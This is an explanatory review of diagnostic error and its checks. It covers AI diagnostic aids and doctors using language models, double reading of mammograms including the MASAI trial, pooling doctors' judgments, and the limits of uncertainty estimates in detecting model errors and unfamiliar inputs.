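Long lists may be hard to use, but neither DDX-BRO nor the Berlin experiment compared lists of different lengths. The students in Berlin wrote down between three and four diagnoses on average whether or not they had a list of 17, so the list doesn't seem to have led them to consider more candidates.

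The most plausible explanation is that the program did little to help residents choose between diagnoses. At discharge, 79% of patients in the program group and 78% in the other had no alternative diagnosis in their records. Residents also ordered tests at similar rates in both groups. For example, 40% of patients in the program group and 38% in the other had a CT scan. If the lists had often persuaded residents to take a new diagnosis seriously, they would probably have ordered more tests to check it.

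A list of diagnoses can remind the doctor to consider stroke in the patient with vertigo, but it does not show which findings would distinguish a stroke from inner-ear inflammation.

The setting may also have mattered, because residents in both groups discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who may already have caught many of the errors that the program could have prevented. Hautz and colleagues add that doctors in an emergency department have to collect information between interruptions. A list can make up for a finding that nobody looked for only if it prompts the doctor to go back and look.

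### Doctors with a language model

A doctor can describe a case to a language model in ordinary words and ask for more than a list of diagnoses, such as which findings favour each one and what to examine next. In a 2024 randomised trial, Goh and colleagues tested whether this helps, using GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), 26 fully trained physicians and 24 residents had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the findings they cited for and against each one, and their next steps.

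*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely. GPT-4 by itself scored 92% on the same cases.

The trial did not measure why physicians using the model did worse than the model alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have asked poor questions, held on to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. If the last two explanations are right, better models alone would not solve the problem, because the physicians already had access to a model that outperformed them.

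Trials since then have had mixed results. A randomised trial of GPT-4, described in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), clinicians wrote a list of possible diagnoses, then revised it with help from AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The share of lists that contained the right diagnosis rose from 29% to 49%. Clinicians considered the right diagnosis more often, as in Berlin, but about half of their revised lists still lacked it.

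The form of a model's advice may matter as much as its accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several ways of presenting such advice to physicians reading medical images. A list of possible diagnoses raised their accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over no advice (confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0). Format had a large effect overall, so physicians can benefit more from the advice when it is presented in a different format.

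*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a more successful design. In this randomised trial of 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT model first assessed each case independently. The model then wrote a comparison that listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Average accuracy was 85% for clinicians who saw the model's assessment first, 82% for those who gave their own assessment first, and 75% for those with traditional resources.

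This design makes it harder to overlook a rival diagnosis, because the clinician sees the disagreement and the reasons for it side by side. The trial tested it against traditional resources rather than ordinary use of the same model, so it's unclear how much the side-by-side display contributed. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of the clinicians who used it.

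Even when such tools don't improve accuracy, they can affect confidence. RheumNow, a news site for rheumatologists, describes an experiment by Johannes Knitza and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without an AI tool called Prof. Valmed. Accuracy was almost identical, but the physicians took 94 seconds per diagnosis with the tool and 206 without it. Like the students with an incomplete list, the physicians were more confident with the tool but not more accurate, and their confidence already exceeded their accuracy without it.

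## When does a second reader catch the first one's error?

A second reader can catch an error if the first reader overlooked or misjudged something visible on the scan. If nothing on the scan points to the true diagnosis, the second reader will usually get it wrong too. The best evidence comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two people examine each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and researchers can later count the cancers that both missed.

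### Two readers and 1,000 patients

Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 patients with a disease each have a scan. In 60 patients, the scan shows no sign of the disease. The other 940 scans show a sign, but any one reader overlooks it in 40 of them, perhaps because of tiredness or haste. One reader therefore misses the disease in 100 patients, or 10%.

If a second reader also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and expect the pair to miss only 1%, or 10 patients. But neither reader can find the 60 whose scans show nothing. Even if their lapses are completely independent, the number that both miss is

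60 + 940 × (40/940)² ≈ 62

The second reader catches 38 of the first reader's 100 errors, all of them lapses. A third reader would catch about two more, but no number of extra readers would catch the other 60. Those require different information, such as a blood test, another type of scan, or the same scan repeated a few days later. A second reading of the first MRI would probably not have helped the 93-year-old man with a brainstem stroke, but a repeat scan did.

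A second pathologist may notice abnormal cells that the first one overlooked on a slide, but if the slide contains none, someone has to take another tissue sample.

In practice, lapses are not fully independent either, because some signs are so faint that most readers miss them. Faint signs and absent signs both cause error correlation, which means that two readers tend to fail on the same cases.

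### How many cancers does a second radiologist add?

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed up 99,013 screening mammograms from the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's opinion. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, an increase of 13%. Six more were found because the staff who took the images had flagged them. Another 162 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next.

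The first reader missed 250 of the 866 known cancers, or 29%. If the second reader had also missed 29%, independently of the first, they would have found about 178 of those 250, but they actually found 82.

English data allow a closer comparison with the example of 1,000 patients. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women, including 382,490 whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Screening found 3,355 cancers in this smaller group. First readers had flagged 3,066 of them and second readers 3,226, so both readers had flagged 2,937.

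Second readers therefore caught about 96% of the cancers that first readers had caught. If they had caught 96% of all the other cancers too, the two readers together would have missed only about 13. But 724 women whom the programme had not called back developed an interval cancer within three years. Lapses by two independent readers cannot explain a number that large. Many of these cancers must have been invisible, very hard to see or not yet there at the time of the screening. (In some cases, one reader may have flagged the cancer and been overruled.)

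Radiologists can try to tell absent signs from overlooked ones by re-examining the old images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. They classified each as a true negative, as showing minimal signs, or as a false negative, meaning that the cancer had been visible. Hindsight may have influenced these judgements, as with the reviews of doctors' biases.

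The additional cancers that second readers find are also less dangerous on average. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covers 805,206 women in England, invasive cancers that only the second reader found averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the rest. More of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts (30.5% versus 22.0%). Finding a cancer early can save a life, but Coolen and colleagues point out that some small, slow-growing cancers would never have caused harm.

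### What happens when the readers disagree?

In the Dutch programme, one reader's suspicion was enough for a woman to be recalled for further tests. The second reader's opinion raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Of the 612 additional women recalled, 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

English screening centres send disagreements between readers to arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%. After arbitration, the rate was 4.08%, lower than with the first reader alone, and 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9%) were flagged only by the second reader.

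Arbitration can also undo a correct second reading. Cooper and colleagues describe Dutch research in which a third reader reviewed disagreements and decided which women to recall. For pairs who had read independently, arbitration would have lowered the recall rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also sensitivity from 83% to 76%. The loss can be smaller. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, reading by two radiologists with a consensus discussion raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, and only one interval cancer had been flagged by the first reader and then dismissed in the discussion.

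A disagreement between readers is itself useful evidence. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of disagreements at one unit in Northern Ireland, involving 815 women. The unit recalled 312 of them and found cancer in 40. That is about 5% of the women whose readers disagreed, compared with about 0.9% of all women screened in the English data. When both readers wrongly judge a mammogram clear, there is no disagreement to signal the error.

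### AI and the second reader in the MASAI trial

Reading every mammogram twice takes a lot of radiologists' time. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested whether an AI program could show which mammograms need a second radiologist. The program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

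*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The table also includes the rate of cancers found at screening, which comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
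| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% less reading, which implies that only about one examination in ten had a second reader. The trial mainly aimed to show that this change would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the apparent reduction could be due to chance.

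The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the fall in interval cancers because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates in the table correspond to about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been close to 75 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers were probably ones that the next screening would have found or that would never have caused harm. The next round of screening could help to tell these apart, since it should find fewer cancers in the same group if this round found them earlier.

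Still, AI-supported reading seems to be at least as good as reading by two radiologists. Fewer interval cancers in the AI-supported group were large (38 versus 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59).

An AI program works from the same image as the radiologists, so it cannot find a cancer that has left no trace there, but it may pick up traces that people overlook. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, Transpara gave the highest risk score to 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. Whether an image seems to show no sign of cancer therefore depends partly on the reader. A radiologist still has to decide whether a woman whose mammogram gets a high score needs more tests.

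A newer version of the program gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The program had become better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not the ones they had missed. One would expect this if many interval cancers were not yet visible.

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. Even with double reading, the German screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016.

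In November 2026, England launched a larger trial of AI-supported reading at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial, called EDITH, but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Should the second reader know the first opinion?

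A second reader who knows the first opinion may go along with it, which radiologists call an alliterative error. Cooper and colleagues tested for this by comparing second readers in England who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, blinded second readers, who couldn't see that decision, disagreed 38.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for unblinded second readers. Cases go to arbitration only when the two readers disagree, so some women probably had unnecessary tests. Of the women recalled after blinded reading, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% after unblinded reading.

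The opposite error, where the second reader misses a cancer because the first reader saw nothing, would be more dangerous. Cooper and colleagues found no sign of this. When the first reader saw no reason to recall a woman at her first screening, the estimated chance that the second reader would ask for a recall was 2.33% with blinding and 2.32% without. Sensitivity was also practically the same (82.4% and 82.6%). This may be because second readers already expect almost every mammogram to be normal, so they learn little from a colleague's "normal".

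By contrast, earlier Dutch research summarised by Cooper and colleagues found higher sensitivity with blinded second readers than with unblinded ones (83.1% versus 75.5%), and fewer interval cancers (1.5 versus 2.1 per 1,000 women). In that programme, every unresolved disagreement led to a recall, so unblinded second readers may have been more reluctant to contradict a colleague. Neither result establishes whether blinding would help in other programmes. The English comparison was observational, and even first readers, who had no earlier opinion to copy, recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, so some of the difference must come from something else, such as the centres or their staff.

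Seniority seems to matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 Scottish examinations in which the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. Pairs who agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but the study had only 11 readers and no data on interval cancers.

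Blinding the second reader is easy when they only need the image. It is harder in an emergency department, where the second doctor usually hears about the patient from the first. A summary like "inner-ear inflammation, vomiting since this morning" includes the diagnosis with the findings, and may leave out that nobody has examined the patient's eyes.

### When do two doctors beat the better one?

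Two opinions are not necessarily better than one if one doctor is much more accurate than the other. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues examined this using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. They combined independent diagnoses by adopting either the diagnosis most doctors had given or that of the most confident doctor. The second rule can also settle a disagreement between two doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, the group outperformed its best member only if the doctors were similarly accurate.

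Suppose two doctors independently judge whether patients have cancer, and each is right 80% of the time. They are both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%, and disagree in 32%. When they disagree, each is right half the time. If the more confident doctor is right in more than half of the disagreements, following that doctor's judgment in those cases is more accurate than relying on either doctor alone.

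Now suppose that the second doctor is right only 60% of the time. The two doctors disagree in 44 of every 100 cases, and the better doctor is right in 32 of those. To beat the better doctor, the confidence rule must pick the right answer in more than 73% of the disagreements. This is hard because doctors' confidence usually differs little between right and wrong diagnoses.

If nobody knows which doctor is better, pooling their judgments is still a reasonable choice. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, groups reading spine images did better than their average member, but they beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), combined lists of diagnoses from as few as two physicians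 were more accurate than individual physicians' lists. The physicians in that study worked from written cases, so they all had the same information.

Relying on the more confident doctor is riskier with real patients than with written cases. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* found that more confident general practitioners were more often right on written cases, but not when they examined actors playing patients. An actor reveals many symptoms only if asked, so two doctors may base their diagnoses on different information, and the more confident one may have asked fewer questions.

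The confidence rule can also make confident errors worse. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* describes experts who diagnosed the same cases twice, months apart. They were more confident on cases where other experts agreed with each other, whether or not the majority was right. When an expert gave two conflicting diagnoses, choosing the more confident one improved accuracy on ordinary cases but reduced it on "wicked" cases, which most experts get wrong. An expert's confidence seems to reflect how convincing a case looks to experts in general, so the most confident expert is unreliable when a case misleads most of them.

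### Second opinions for referred patients

Unlike a second reader of a mammogram, a specialist who sees a referred patient can ask new questions and order new tests. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and Beckman, 2017) compared diagnoses before and after referral for 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had sent to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis was the same in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and clearly different in 21%.

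A Mayo Clinic press release summarises this as up to 88% of patients going home with a new or refined diagnosis. But refining a diagnosis doesn't necessarily mean correcting an error. If a primary care doctor writes "abdominal pain, possibly gallstones" and the specialist confirms gallstones, the referral has worked as intended.

The 21% is a better estimate of how often the first diagnosis was wrong, but Van Such and colleagues took the specialist centre's final diagnosis as correct, with no independent check such as an autopsy or long follow-up. The specialists were probably right more often, since they had more test results and the disease had had longer to produce symptoms, but some of the changed diagnoses may have been new errors. Because the specialists had more information, it is also impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from having a second doctor and how much came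 from the additional tests.

The 21% also does not apply to primary care in general. Clinicians mostly refer patients whose problems are unusual or unclear, so the first diagnoses of these patients should be wrong more often than average. The sample included every referral by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, but only an equal number of randomly chosen referrals by physicians. It left out patients who were not referred because their clinicians felt sure enough of the diagnosis.

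### Checking every case or only the doubtful ones

James Naessens, who led the Mayo Clinic research, wants to encourage second opinions "when the provider is not certain". This uses specialists efficiently if doctors feel doubt in the cases they are most likely to get wrong, and to some extent they do. But a doctor who is certain of a wrong diagnosis will not ask for a second opinion. According to the same press release, primary care providers may be more confident than is warranted, and Naessens worries about the patients whom nobody refers.

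If the faculty physicians in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues had sought a second opinion only when they felt unsure, they would have left about a quarter of their errors unchecked.

The gap would be larger in breast screening. Dutch radiologists had a category for unclear findings that needed further tests, and using it led to a recall. For all 82 cancers that only the second reader caught, the first reader had classified the mammogram as normal or benign. Giving second readings only to mammograms that the first reader classified as unclear would have missed all 82. Some of those first readers may have hesitated, but their classifications didn't show it.

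Reading everything twice can be affordable. Coolen and colleagues put the total cost of a Dutch screening examination in 2014 at €66, of which less than a tenth went to the radiologists. The second reading therefore cost at most about €3.30 per woman, or roughly €4,000 per additional cancer, not counting further tests for the additional women recalled. A second doctor in an emergency department would cost far more per patient, because that doctor has to repeat the questions and the examination.

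Nobody seems to have run a trial that directly compares selecting cases by the first reader's doubt with giving every case a second reading. MASAI used a third option, in which an AI risk score selected cases without relying on the first radiologist's doubt. A hospital could do something similar with simpler rules, such as requiring a second examination for every young patient with sudden, persistent vertigo, because doctors miss strokes especially often in this group, and for a random sample of patients whose first doctor felt sure.

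## Why do uncertainty estimates miss some model errors?

An uncertainty estimate is a number computed from a model to indicate how likely its answer is to be wrong. A hospital could accept the model's low-uncertainty answers and send the other cases to a doctor. This would catch many errors, especially for cases that fall between two diseases in the training data. But most estimates come from the same internal values as the answer. If those values don't separate a stroke from inner-ear inflammation, the estimate can't either. An estimate can also miss an error when the model has the right information but something else outweighs it.

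### Four kinds of estimate

A program that identifies disease on a scan first turns the image into a list of internal values, called its learned representation. It then uses this list to compute a probability for each possible answer. Developers can estimate uncertainty from the probabilities, from the representation, or by comparing several answers.

| Estimate | How it works | Sign of a possible error |
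|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Takes the probability of the most likely answer | The probability is low |
| Entropy | Measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers | Many answers remain plausible |
| Disagreement | Compares repeated answers from one model, or answers from separately trained copies (an ensemble) | The answers differ |
| Distance | Measures how far the input's representation lies from those of the training examples | The representation is unusual |

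The top answer's probability and the entropy can rank cases differently. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 50% chance. If one other answer gets the remaining 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If 50 other answers split the remaining 50% equally, the entropy is 3.8 bits, although the top probability is the same.

Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so counting each wording as a different answer would exaggerate their uncertainty. A measure called semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups.

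Developers also use these scores to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input absent from the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a program trained only on tissue slides. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the simple top probability is still highly competitive with the many more complicated scores proposed for this task.

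Researchers usually judge an uncertainty estimate by its AUROC, the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the estimate is used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, the AUROC is the chance that it is higher for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one.

### Which errors do the estimates catch?

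Uncertainty estimates work well when a case fits more than one known answer. Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of them show things from several categories, so more than one label is correct. Five image models were, on average, clearly more uncertain about these photographs than about others.

Repeated sampling catches language model errors that change from one answer to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four models and drew 15 more answers to each question. They separated the errors that a model repeated all 15 times from those that varied. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions.

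| Estimate | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. They did not select errors by probability, so the second row is more informative. It shows that a model's probabilities also did little to distinguish its repeated errors from correct answers.

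Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of the total as models improve. Their cause is unclear, though Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

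### When two inputs have the same representation

For any input x, write e(x) for its representation, and g for any calculation that turns a representation into an uncertainty score. If two inputs have the same representation, then

e(x₁) = e(x₂), so g(e(x₁)) = g(e(x₂))

This holds for the top probability, the entropy, the distance from the training data and any other choice of g. It also holds for repeated sampling, because each answer is equally likely for both inputs, even though individual answers may vary by chance. The likelihood ratio of any such score is therefore 1.

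If unfamiliar inputs produce the same range of internal values as familiar ones, with the same frequencies, no score computed from those values can tell the two groups apart better than chance. This is true even though two real inputs seldom have exactly the same representation.

Uncertainty estimates can get around this limit in two ways. In an ensemble, each copy has its own representation, so the ensemble can separate the inputs if at least one copy does. An estimate can also use an earlier stage of the model, before the difference disappears. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) does this for programs that locate and name objects in images. It uses the last stage before the layers that serve only the known classes, because those layers aren't trained to preserve what distinguishes an unknown object.

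### A hundred strokes at 97% confidence

The model described earlier receives videos of patients' eyes, but its internal values don't reflect whether one eye sits higher than the other. Its training videos might have come from a balance clinic where every patient had one of two inner-ear diseases, A or B. If 97% of the training patients with a particular internal value had disease A, the model would give A a probability of 97% for patients with that value.

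An emergency department then starts using the model. Of its patients, 10,000 have this internal value, and 100 of them have a stroke, which was never a label in the training data. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

| Patients | Number | Model's answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-ear disease A or B | 9,900 | A, 97% | 9,603 | 297 |
| Stroke | 100 | A, 97% | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | A, 97% | 9,603 | 397 |

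The model misses every stroke, each time with 97% confidence, yet its calibration looks sound because it is right 96% of the time at that confidence. If the hospital checked the diagnoses of 500 of these patients, it should expect about 20 errors instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

Lowering the threshold for calling a doctor would not help, because any threshold that catches these strokes also sends the other 9,900 patients to the doctor. Sampling would not help either. If the hospital drew 15 answers per patient at these probabilities, all 15 would be "A" for about 63% of patients with a stroke and the same share of patients without one.

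*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives another example of a calibrated model, which assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. The group could consist of one half in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

They call the error that comes from merging such subgroups the grouping loss, and separate it from two other sources of error:

total error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

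The irreducible loss is what would remain even if the model gave each person's true risk. In this example, the total error, measured as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), is 0.24. The calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.08. Two thirds of the error comes from failing to separate the halves, which a calibration check does not detect.

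Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a minimum for the grouping loss by dividing cases with the same confidence into regions and comparing how often each outcome occurs across them. They found grouping loss in existing image and language models, particularly when the test data differed from the training data. But their method needs cases with known answers, so a hospital with no confirmed strokes in its data could not discover the problem this way.

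*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect such missing information. A model may give heads a 50% chance because the coin is fair, or because the model cannot distinguish a coin biased towards heads from one biased towards tails.

To find out whether a model is uncertain because of chance or missing information, Johnson and colleagues train it on two independent answers to each question. Two flips of a fair coin match half the time. If the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model doesn't know which, two flips match 82% of the time, so seeing the first helps to predict the second. A model that predicts better after seeing the first answer must be missing information about the coin. This test could reveal that the eye model lacks information for separating diseases A and B. It would not single out the 100 stroke patients, because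 they have the same representation as the other patients and would get the same score.

### Why would a model lose the difference?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier is trained to tell known classes apart, so nothing in training makes it learn what separates them from unknown classes. For example, a network can learn to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

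In one test, researchers trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was right 95% of the time, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's representations of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A distance score ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only about 54% of the time (AUROC 0.537). In another test, a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks.

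A model with only two or three classes is an extreme case. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using three collections of unfamiliar images. For each model, they set a threshold on the top probability so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed too.

Missing information explains only part of this. Li and colleagues tested how much information the representations still contained by training a linear classifier on labelled representations of familiar and unfamiliar images. For the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest collection was just over 0.05 short of perfect, so most of the difference was still in the representation, but the usual scores didn't capture it. They call the shortfall irreducible, though a more complex classifier might have found further differences.

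Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same pattern in 19 tests with images and text. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, while scores based only on familiar examples did worse. Developers usually have only familiar examples, because they don't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### Half of a likelihood ratio

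A distance score can fail even when the representation contains the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the score depends only on how common a value is among familiar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, an internal value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for one kind of unfamiliar input. Inputs with values of 2 and −2 get the same distance score because they are equally far from the familiar average, even though 2 is the average for the unfamiliar inputs.

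But the value 2 is about 7 times as likely for the unfamiliar kind as for familiar inputs, whereas −2 is about 400 times as likely for familiar inputs. The score treats strong evidence that an input is familiar the same as evidence that it is unfamiliar. As in pseudodiagnosticity, the score leaves out how likely the value is under the alternative, but a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't look up that likelihood.

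Li and colleagues improved a distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the internal values that best separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. But values chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images made the score worse on others.

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran found that a distance-based score had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but the model's training data had included memos, so it was correct to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The test with dogs does not have this flaw, because the network's training images included no dogs.

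### A tissue model that accepts photographs

A model trained on only one kind of image may also lose the information that identifies that kind. If every training image shows colon tissue, knowing that an image shows tissue doesn't help the model tell which type of tissue it is. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that an idealised training process discards such information completely. Their proof assumes that training keeps as little information as possible while still predicting the labels, and that the features identifying the kind of image are independent of those that separate the classes.

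Real training does not compress information that thoroughly, so Yang and colleagues tested networks on 11 specialised image collections. The table shows results for a network trained to recognise types of colon tissue. Each score accepted 95% of familiar images. The images from elsewhere included handwritten digits, street numbers, photographs and chest X-rays. The unseen tissue types came from the same collection as the training images, but the researchers left them out of training.

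| Score | Images from elsewhere missed | Unseen tissue types missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Distance in the tissue network | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Distance in a general-purpose network | 0.0% | 67.4% |

The top probability missed 38% of the handwritten digits and 96% of the texture images, but only 3% of the chest X-rays. The general-purpose network was trained on a wide variety of images, and its representation separated all three kinds from tissue images almost perfectly.

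Yang and colleagues take this as evidence for their theory, but acknowledge that they did not directly measure how much information the tissue network had lost. The second row suggests that much of the information was still in the network but did not affect the probabilities. The distance score used the same network as the top probability, yet missed far fewer images.

The last column matters more for a pathologist, because a laboratory is more likely to receive an unfamiliar type of tissue than a handwritten digit. All three scores missed at least 40% of the unfamiliar tissue images, and the general-purpose network did worst. Its representation was good at recognising tissue in general but not at separating tissue types.

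### Do ensembles help?

Separately trained copies of a model could learn to detect different things, as two radiologists can. But training on the same images and labels can lead every copy to ignore the same difference between images. If that happens, the copies will agree on the wrong answer. More training data of the same kind may even make agreement more likely, because it narrows the range of what the copies can learn.

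In a related method, Li and colleagues kept a network's representation fixed and considered many possible versions of its final step, weighted by how well each fitted the training data. As they added familiar examples to the training data, the versions became more alike and detected unfamiliar images less well. This is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, which can develop different representations.

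More direct tests also found too little disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained graph neural networks, which analyse items and the links between them, made nearly the same predictions even on shifted data where their errors increased. It also notes that ensembles of ordinary image classifiers usually disagree more.

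*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes an experiment that combined networks into groups and measured how much the groups' average predictions differed. The predictions of larger groups differed less, and the differences became less useful for telling photographs of street numbers from the familiar images. Making a single network wider had a similar effect on these differences, even with fairly small networks.

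In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), ensembles were more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, which its creators filtered to fool an earlier network, so this result probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary images.

### Do larger models or an "other" category help?

Larger models miss fewer unfamiliar images, but they still miss many. On the hardest collection used by Li and colleagues, checking the top probability failed to flag 83% of unfamiliar images with one of the smallest models and 56% with the largest.

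Some of the improvement may come from the training data rather than size. In a wider comparison of 54 models, detection on this collection improved sharply for models previously trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which was the source of the "unfamiliar" images. A model can keep the information that separates a class if its training made that information useful, even if a developer later narrows the list of possible answers.

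Developers can also add an "other" category and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" category, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. An "other" category for the eye model would need examples with the features that distinguish strokes from inner-ear disease.

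A related method trains the model to be uncertain about a varied set of outside images. In Li and colleagues' test, this helped the model detect most unfamiliar classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or slightly different images of known classes. A hospital that used this method might catch more unknown diseases but misdiagnose more known ones after buying a new scanner.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

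Language models sometimes give a confident wrong answer even though they can produce the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, using versions of the Mistral, Llama and Gemma language models. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project. They describe such changes as "seemingly trivial".

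Some of the model's answers became wrong. The researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first word or word fragment of its answer, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

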